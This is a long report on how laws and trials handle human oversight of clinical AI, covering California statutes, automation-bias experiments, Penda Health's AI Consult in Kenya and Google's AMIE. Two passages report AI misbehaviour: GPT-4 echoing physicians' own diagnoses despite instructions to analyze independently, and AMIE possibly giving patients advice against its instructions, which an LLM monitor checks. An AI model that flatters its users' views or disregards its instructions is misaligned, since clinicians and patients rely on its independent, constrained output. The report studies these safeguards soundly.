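The dropped clause had weaknesses. A physician who glanced at one blood pressure reading before approving a draft could say that the decision did not rest solely on the software, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. The clause could also have prohibited good care, such as a physician accepting a correct and urgent warning without looking further. Newsom might have objected to it too. He vetoed AB 2575, a bill to protect clinicians who override AI, partly because he found its "solely based on" standard impractical.

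The more important loss was probably the requirement that the professional exercise judgment. Once the legislature had replaced "ensure" with "reasonable steps", hospitals no longer needed to guarantee that physicians exercised judgment, so a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that they did would have been workable. Holland & Knight paraphrase the law as imposing that duty. The nurses' union got a firmer ban on replacing clinicians, but the act does not rule out the sign-off arrangement that the union opposed. A Senate analysis of August 14 still included the union's statement that the bill required a professional to "independently review and approve" decisions, although that requirement had been removed six weeks earlier.

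### Sixty refills in thirty minutes

A physician approves all 60 refill decisions that an AI system has drafted, spending 30 seconds on each. One renews lisinopril at 10 mg.

The physician approved the lisinopril draft, so it is not clear that the system performed the function independently. A regulator could argue that approving a draft without reading it is only a formality and that the software made the decision. The statute does not define "independently", so a court would have to decide how carefully a clinician must review a draft for the approval to count as the clinician's own decision. The clinic would have a much weaker defense if a medical assistant had approved the queued drafts instead.

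Whether a clinic has met its duty to protect independent judgment depends more on what the clinic does than on what the physician does. Suppose the clinic allots half an hour to the queue and penalizes anyone who takes longer. Checking the blood pressure, potassium, kidney function and recent notes might take two minutes per patient, or two hours for the queue. The physician can legally reject a draft but has no practical chance to find out which ones to reject, and there is a good argument that the clinic has taken that ability away. If the physician instead had the whole afternoon free and chose to hurry, the clinic may well have complied, even though the patients got the same 30 seconds of attention.

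Thirty seconds can be enough for a physician to make a sensible decision if the screen shows normal results from last month and an unchanged dose, but it is hardly enough to find a missing potassium result. A physician who spent 10 seconds on each of 50 simple requests and 130 seconds on each of 10 difficult ones would also finish in half an hour, and would have worked far more carefully than one who spent 30 seconds on each. The law sets no minimum review time or maximum queue length, and it does not prohibit approving drafts in bulk. It also does not require the clinic to record whether anyone opened the chart, although that record would be the most useful evidence in a dispute.

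A clinic that took the duty seriously could remove requests with missing or abnormal results from the fast queue, display the relevant results beside each draft and make rejection as easy as approval. It could also test whether physicians catch errors by inserting a few drafts with known mistakes, kept separate from live prescriptions. The statute mentions none of these measures. Until a board or court interprets "reasonable steps", a clinic might argue that a reject button and a written policy are enough.

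The physician also has duties under older law. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that a prescriber needs an appropriate prior examination and a medical indication, and must meet the standard of care. The law does not require an in-person visit for every decision, so an established patient's refill can be proper without one. If the lisinopril patient had a potassium of 5.9 and the physician never checked it, the board could investigate the physician even without AB 1979, though it would be harder for it to act against the clinic that set the pace.

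### Other kinds of state rule

SB 503, signed with AB 1979 and also effective on January 1, 2027, requires developers to tell the organizations that use their decision support about its intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance. Both developers and these organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce biased effects on patients. For California clinics, the required disclosures partly replace the federal ones that end on December 28, 2026.

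A 2024 California law, SB 1120, governs insurers' coverage decisions. Insurers may use AI to help make these decisions, but only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. According to CalMatters, an insurer's software must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The rule is more specific than AB 1979 because it identifies the decision a person must make and applies only when that decision goes against the patient. Like AB 1979, it doesn't ensure that the reviewer pays attention to each case, and a reviewer could still sign 60 denials in half an hour.

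In 2025, Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative and supporting work. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve diagnoses and treatment plans that AI produced. SB 903 made an exception for therapeutic chatbots cleared by FDA, while AB 1979 has no exception for any device. Newsom vetoed SB 903 because he thought its definitions were so broad that they could harm legitimate clinical tools. Banning AI from a whole service is easier to enforce than a duty to protect clinicians' judgment, but a ban also excludes any system that turns out to be safe and helps people who cannot find a therapist.

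Laws on protected titles regulate what a system claims to be. California's AB 489, passed in 2025, prohibits AI from misrepresenting itself as a licensed health professional and lets the licensing boards act against both developers and the businesses that deploy it. In May 2026, Pennsylvania filed a complaint over the same problem against Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots. These laws protect people who might mistake a chatbot for a doctor, but they don't address the refill queue, where the software claims no title and a physician's name is on every prescription.

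## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong AI advice

Neither FDA's exemption for decision support nor California's new law guarantees that clinicians will notice wrong advice. Researchers have tested whether they do by planting errors in AI advice and measuring how much worse the clinicians' answers become. Other experiments also measure under-reliance, in which a clinician rejects correct advice.

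### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

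Three physicians scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was larger, at 18.3 points. These averages cover all six vignettes, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the adjusted drop there was about 28 points.

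The comparison group received correct advice throughout, and the trial had no group without access to AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Twenty hours of training did not prevent automation bias but may have reduced it, which the trial could not test without an untrained group. Each group had 22 physicians, all from one country, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

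An older experiment on mammograms, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found much larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed that the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

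A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a program may not have been influenced by it, because a confusing case can mislead both in the same way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family physicians and simulated patients. In some consultations the physicians saw an AI assistant's suggestions, and in the others the assistant ran unseen in the background. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they could not. The advice itself therefore accounts for perhaps 17 points, and that difference was not statistically significant. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the assistant, counting a case as correct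 if the right diagnosis was among up to three they submitted. One of the three authors works for the assistant's maker.

### Correct advice that clinicians don't use

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and others only conventional resources. They planted no errors in GPT-4's advice. The 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. That estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 30 points, but the result suggests that physicians had access to good advice and made little use of it. *AI Consilium*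 (2026) notes that a 2025 follow-up study of patient-care tasks, instead of diagnosis, found higher scores with GPT-4, though physicians also took longer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both failures in the same people. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with cited sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

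In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and the system was right. Physicians took the correct advice in 110 of these and failed to take it in 61. In another 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the system was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these. Physicians' failure to take good advice therefore left more than three times as many errors as bad advice created, mainly because the system was usually right. The two failures occurred at almost the same rate, about 36% and 35%.

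### Counting both kinds of error

An invented example shows how these failures combine. In a clinic's 1,000 cases, the clinician alone would make 200 errors and the system alone would make 100. The clinician sees the system's output in every case and makes the final decision. The clinician rejects 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which causes 45 errors, and accepts 60% of the 100 wrong ones, which lets through another 60, for a total of 105 errors.

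With the final say, the clinician made 95 fewer errors than they would have made alone, but five more than the system would have made alone, because they corrected 40 of the system's mistakes and changed 45 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Giving the clinician the final say improves on the system alone only if the clinician corrects more mistakes than they introduce. In the table, one figure changes at a time.

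| Change | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Total errors | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | 105 | 100 |
| Clinician accepts 50% of wrong outputs | 45 | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| Clinician rejects 4% of correct outputs | 36 | 60 | 96 | 100 |
| System errs in 200 cases | 40 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| System errs in 60 cases | 47 | 36 | 83 | 60 |

A small change in the clinician's behavior, or a change in the system's error rate, can determine whether the clinician's final say reduces or increases errors. The same clinician removes a net 40 errors when the system errs in 200 cases, but adds a net 23 when it errs in 60. To break even with the more accurate system, the clinician would have to reject no more than about 2.5% of its correct outputs. A final say that used to help can therefore start to do harm as systems improve, even if the clinician is no more careless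 than before.

The example assumes that a clinician who rejects a wrong output always finds the right answer, but in practice some will replace one mistake with another. It also counts all errors equally. Needlessly rejecting a lisinopril renewal may delay the patient's medication by a day, whereas approving one despite a potassium of 5.9 could be dangerous. If most of the 40 mistakes that the clinician catches are dangerous, five extra errors may be acceptable.

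Experiments also show that the benefit depends on how good the system is. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) chose hard cases in which their treatment model did badly. A panel of five sepsis experts judged which treatments were optimal. Always following the model's single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. The gain over no advice was not statistically significant, but physicians who saw the recommendation clearly did better than the model. Many responded to a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it, with somewhat more or less fluid or blood-pressure medication, and this was often the better choice.

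### Remedies that researchers have tested

FDA's fourth criterion relies on showing clinicians the basis for the advice, but an experiment by Jabbour's team casts doubt on this remedy. Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own and 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Because the experiment included a baseline without AI, it shows that bad advice can be worse than none, which Qazi and colleagues could not show. Adding explanations to the biased predictions raised accuracy to 63.9%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, revealing the model's reasoning also failed to undo the effect of its biased answers on physicians, although the estimates are extremely imprecise.

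Citations may make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gave up their own right answer in 2 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the system's wrong answer, and in 15 of 23 when they thought at least one source did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some wrong answers may have been more plausible and also come with more plausible sources. Still, the pattern is consistent with the problem that a language model's stated reasons can all be accurate even when its conclusion is wrong.

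Another idea is to offer several options so that the clinician has to choose. FDA's 2022 guidance relied on this idea when it treated a list as support and a single answer as direction. Sivaraman and colleagues tested it with 228 critical care physicians, who saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Physicians who saw options to consider chose an optimal treatment in 47.9% of decisions, about the same as with no advice. Those who saw options to avoid did so in 42.9%, significantly worse than the 56.3% with a single recommendation. Physicians avoided the treatments on the list of options to avoid even when the list was poor. Several participants found conflicting options frustrating. A few, mostly in the group with one recommendation, wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. This was one experiment on one kind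 of decision, and the single recommendation did not significantly beat the options to consider, but the results don't support the view that a list protects clinicians from bad advice.

Having clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the advice sounds more promising. Xu, a researcher at Columbia University, reports in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that people, including physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the order with 70 US physicians and the same vignettes as Goh and colleagues. One group answered before seeing the analysis of a customized GPT-4, while the other saw it from the start. The system then compared the physician's assessment with its own and criticized each diagnosis, so the trial tested this critique as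 well as the order.

Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 82% and those who saw it first scored 85%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. Among physicians who answered first, these decisions improved in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and got worse in 12. Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone, which scored 87%. But Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's analysis, so their trial cannot show whether physicians catch more errors when they answer first. Answering first might slightly reduce accuracy when the advice is good but prevent a larger loss when it is bad.

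The trial also found that when physicians pasted their own answers in with the case, GPT-4 tended to repeat them, despite instructions to analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician went first, compared with 3% where the AI went first. This repetition makes GPT-4's analysis a poor check on the physician's judgment. The obvious fix is for physicians to record their judgment but withhold it from the model until it has finished its own analysis.

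Lawmakers tend to hold physicians responsible for the result, on the theory that this will make them check more carefully. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 physicians on a Chinese research platform. All of them diagnosed ten vignettes, saw GPT-5.2's advice and could then revise their diagnoses. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference: they got 59.6% right, against 59.2% for physicians who were given no statement about responsibility. Telling them that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers may have made them worse, at 49.6%. Prompts about responsibility that appeared only when physician and AI disagreed raised accuracy to 71.7%, which was 12.5 points higher than with no statement (interval 4.3 to 20.7).

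The physicians who got these prompts also changed their answers more often than the control group, so much of the gain may have come from taking good advice they would otherwise have ignored, rather than from catching the AI's mistakes. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the finding needs repeating, and Liu and Wu warn that people may tire of the prompts. The null result for full responsibility is more important for policy, because it suggests that naming the person who is answerable does little by itself to improve that person's review.

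Showing uncertainty produced the clearest success against planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial similar in design to that of Qazi and colleagues. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each case. The light was based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw the advice alone.

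The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The traffic light is also only as reliable as the models behind it. They can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice. But an error that all the models share, perhaps because the chart omits a fact, would get a green light, and the physician might then check the advice less than with no light.

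### Loss of skill

In the invented example, the clinician's own error rate stayed at 200 in 1,000, but regular use of AI might raise it, and a clinician who has lost skill would presumably also catch fewer of the system's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

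A fall of six points within three months is worrying if AI caused it, but the study was observational, and a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have produced part of the drop. The study also does not show whether the decline continues or whether skill returns when doctors practice without AI. The task was visual detection, so the result may not apply to the judgment involved in renewing lisinopril. The practical risk for a clinic is that its doctors may have lost skill they need when the software is down or wrong.

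### What vignettes leave out

Nearly all of these experiments used invented or simplified encounters. A written vignette gives the physician the history, examination and test results, so the physician doesn't have to do the work of finding out what is wrong with a patient and noticing what is missing. Physicians in a clinic can ask the patient another question, repeat a potassium test or recall what happened last year, any of which might help them catch bad advice. But they also have far less time. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' experiment spent more than ten minutes on each case, while the physician with 60 refills has 30 seconds for each.

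The planted errors were also unrealistically frequent. In the Qazi trial, three of the six recommendations offered to the flawed-advice group were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions on the mammograms. Physicians who see that many errors can easily become suspicious. Those who see a single error among hundreds of correct outputs may have stopped checking, so clinicians in practice could do worse than those in the trials. But physicians may also check more carefully when a wrong answer could harm a patient, which it cannot in a vignette. Experiments that last about an hour cannot show which effect is larger or how trust develops over months of use.

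*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying AI by comparing the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. The result does not support so strong a conclusion, because if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions that physicians would have reached anyway, the notes would look alike even if nobody had checked its work. To find out whether physicians catch errors in practice, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong and what then happened to the patients, which is why field studies such as the one in Penda Health's Nairobi clinics matter.

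## Penda Health's AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Two large studies there have tested AI Consult, an AI assistant that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts only when it rates a problem as serious, on real patients. In a 2025 study, physicians who reviewed the notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool. A randomized trial published in 2026 found no significant difference in how often patients' treatment failed.

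Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a supervised one-year internship. They see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do, so AI Consult leaves decisions to people who have less training than physicians but carry full responsibility for the patient. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one of them, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

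### Why clinicians override alerts

Clinicians dismiss most warnings from older software. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, 5.1 million prescribed drugs at two Saudi hospitals set off about 4.4 million alerts. Clinicians overrode 95% of them, often without recording a reason. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts per drug ordered.

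Many overrides are correct. For example, a physician might add a potassium supplement to lisinopril because the patient's potassium is low, and have already booked a blood test. The physician would learn nothing new from an alert that the combination can raise potassium. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study, and one of the most common reasons clinicians gave was that they would monitor the patient. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the researchers had picked drugs whose alerts clinicians often overrode.

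Clinicians who see many unimportant warnings may start to dismiss the important ones too, a problem called alert fatigue. Screening out trivial alerts only partly solves this. The US practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already screened out trivial drug-interaction alerts, but their clinicians still accepted only 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers sampled overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged about a third of them inappropriate, including some that put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. Poly and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by the harm they could prevent, as Penda did.

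### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda's first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, which runs automatically. A clinician fills in the patient's main complaint and vital signs, then the notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. Each time the clinician moves on from one of these parts, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

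When the clinician enters a diagnosis, for example, the model receives it along with the patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint, notes and test results. Penda's standing instructions to the model describe the clinics, summarize local guidelines and give sample cases for each level of severity. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

| Color | What the clinician sees | Example from Penda's instructions |
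|---|---|---|
| Green | A checkmark | A simple urinary infection, supported by the urine test |
| Yellow | A bell, which the clinician may open or ignore | Appendicitis is plausible but unconfirmed |
| Red | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing | A child has a cough and difficulty breathing, but no recorded breathing rate |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the plan or leave it as it is. Clinicians have the same authority whatever the alert's color, and severity affects only how hard the advice is to miss. In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhea, then removed the drug after receiving a red alert because the child had no identified infection that it treats.

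Penda had to adjust the threshold for red alerts and the timing of the check. Early versions gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. It also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

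Clinicians using AI Consult commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's comment on it. But the model receives that diagnosis before it responds, so a green checkmark is not an independent second opinion. The trial by Everett and colleagues had the same weakness.

### What reviewers found in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, scored the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

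In February the clinicians had only initial training. From March 1, Penda also coached them, tracked how they responded to alerts and praised those who used the tool well. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with AI Consult.

| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction from March 1 | Visits per error avoided, from March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11 |
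| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 14 |

The February reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Coaching probably explains part of the later improvement, but Penda also revised the alert thresholds and made a slow system much faster during the first month. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

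The reviewers saw only the records, so they could not tell whether a clinician had failed to ask a question or had asked it and not written down the answer. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 for those without it by the end of the study, so some of the improvement in history-taking may be better note-keeping. Better note-keeping explains less well why they prescribed fewer wrong medications, since prescriptions appear in the record either way.

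Physicians who scored the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement of only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI, so either they applied a strict standard or much of the care was poor. OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the result, paid for the study, chose the reviewers and took part in the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. The reviewers did not know which group each visit belonged to, which protects against some of the bias OpenAI's involvement could cause.

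Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits also took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

### Warnings left in red

Penda measured uptake mainly by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the record was red. A clinician who fixed the problem would normally get a yellow or green response on the next check. For comparison, Penda ran AI Consult invisibly for clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

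At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, which suggests clinicians were often missing or ignoring the pop-ups. Penda then told each clinician their rate and how it ranked among colleagues. The rate fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% without it. The share of visits with a red first response from the model on any part of the record also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, though they may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

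The left-in-red rate measures agreement between clinician and system, which does not establish that either is right. One clinician complained about red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medication down. If the injection was the right choice, keeping it would still have raised that clinician's rate. Clinicians had the final say, but Penda's ranking gave them a reason not to overrule the system.

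The colors were informative about treatment. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54.0% of those that ended in yellow and 33.6% of those that ended in green. By their judgment, about a third of the unresolved red alerts were false alarms, and a clinician who took green as approval would have missed an error in about a third of the green visits. For tests, the colors were not useful to clinicians, because the error rate was about 30% whichever color came last.

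Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and its reviewers concluded that AI Consult's advice had caused no harm in any of them. Two of the reports concerned deaths that followed red alerts. A young adult with chest pain saw a clinician who had no access to the tool, so the alerts stayed hidden. An infant with low oxygen saw a clinician who had access, but red alerts did not display reliably that early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

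### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial of the tool's effect on patients' outcomes, run between April 22 and July 16, 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group each patient was in, judged whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. Failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription within 14 days.

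Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while a second contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is the better estimate and corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

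The notes improved again. In 2,000 reviewed visits, clinicians with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and for their treatment plan. But when the researchers counted specific actions instead of rating notes, they found little improvement. Clinicians made the correct antibiotic decision for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but together with the main result they suggest that the notes improved more than the care.

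The panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Clinicians follow most drug alerts less often, although this comparison is generous because it counts partial compliance. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

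Bad advice cannot account for most of the 716 unjustified responses, because the panel had doubts about the advice in only 82 of the 1,000 alerts. Clinicians rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. In at least 400 of those, the panel had no doubts about the advice and presumably faulted the clinicians for not acting on enough of it. Clinicians in the vignette experiments were similarly reluctant to use good advice. The panel may have been too harsh, since a clinician might have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient could not afford a test. The panel members also saw the model's advice before judging the responses, which exposed them to automation bias.

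The panel rated 4.2% of the red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier study by many of the same researchers, examined 1,469 records from the first version of AI Consult and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from that version had found none. The difference is a good reason to have outsiders review a tool's advice, and to review more than 100 cases.

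The trial's abstract describes AI Consult as safe, but according to the discussion section, the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. It offered clinicians no extra incentives to use AI Consult, although the 2025 study had found much larger effects once Penda began coaching. It also started four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks learning from the tool. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left less room for improvement. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but that would not help much if clinicians continued to act on only part of it.

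The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no role in designing or analyzing it, but had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researchers say the findings still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. Physicians there might gain less from a check on their work and be quicker to dismiss it.

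Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. That left Penda to decide which problems were serious enough to interrupt a clinician, and it did so mainly by rewording its instructions to the model.

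## Google's AMIE with advice withheld until a physician approves

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is an experimental language-model system that interviews and diagnoses patients through a text chat. Google has tested having a physician check the result, the reverse of the arrangement at Penda, where software checks the notes of the clinician who interviews the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarded version of AMIE that must not give a patient "individualized medical advice" until a physician approves it. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis tailored to the patient, or a recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals, lifestyle changes or other interventions to suit the patient's needs.

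Guarded AMIE drafts its advice for a physician to approve, but it interviews the patient alone, and no clinician approves its questions or its decision that it has asked enough.

### From the interview to the approved message

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells AMIE she has had chest discomfort on and off for four months. AMIE first asks about the discomfort, her past illnesses, her medications and her family's health, and updates a summary of the case as it goes. Once it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that could tell them apart. Burning after heavy meals would suggest acid reflux, while tightness on the stairs that passes with rest would suggest angina, a sign of narrowed heart arteries. She describes the tightness and says it hasn't changed since it began. AMIE summarizes what she has told it, asks for corrections and tells her that a physician will review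 the conversation. If she asks whether the problem is her heart, AMIE must decline to answer, even if angina is at the top of its list.

AMIE then writes a note in a standard format that covers what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. For this patient, the plan might be a heart tracing, blood tests and a referral to a cardiologist. AMIE also drafts a message to her explaining the diagnoses and plan in plain language.

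On Monday a physician opens the case in the "clinician cockpit", a screen that Vedadi's team designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation. The physician reschedules the heart tracing for that day, adds a warning to call an ambulance if the tightness comes on at rest, and sends the message.

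Seeing the conversation on screen helps the physician review the note independently, because they can check it against the patient's own words. But if AMIE had asked only about meals, the physician might have found reflux convincing from the note and seen nothing in the conversation to contradict it.

### The component that checks each message

Worried patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may answer despite its instructions. A second component therefore checks each of AMIE's messages before the patient sees it. If the component detects individualized advice, it revises the message, up to three times so that the patient doesn't wait too long.

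This component is also a language model, which works from a written definition of advice and 11 examples. Three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations to test it. Agreement among the three was 80%, so the researchers used the labels of the two who agreed most often. The component matched those labels about 96% of the time. At about 13 turns per conversation, roughly four conversations in ten would contain at least one misjudged turn if errors were spread at random. Some of those errors would only cause a harmless message to be rewritten. But the researchers tuned the component's instructions on the same set of conversations, so it might do worse on new ones.

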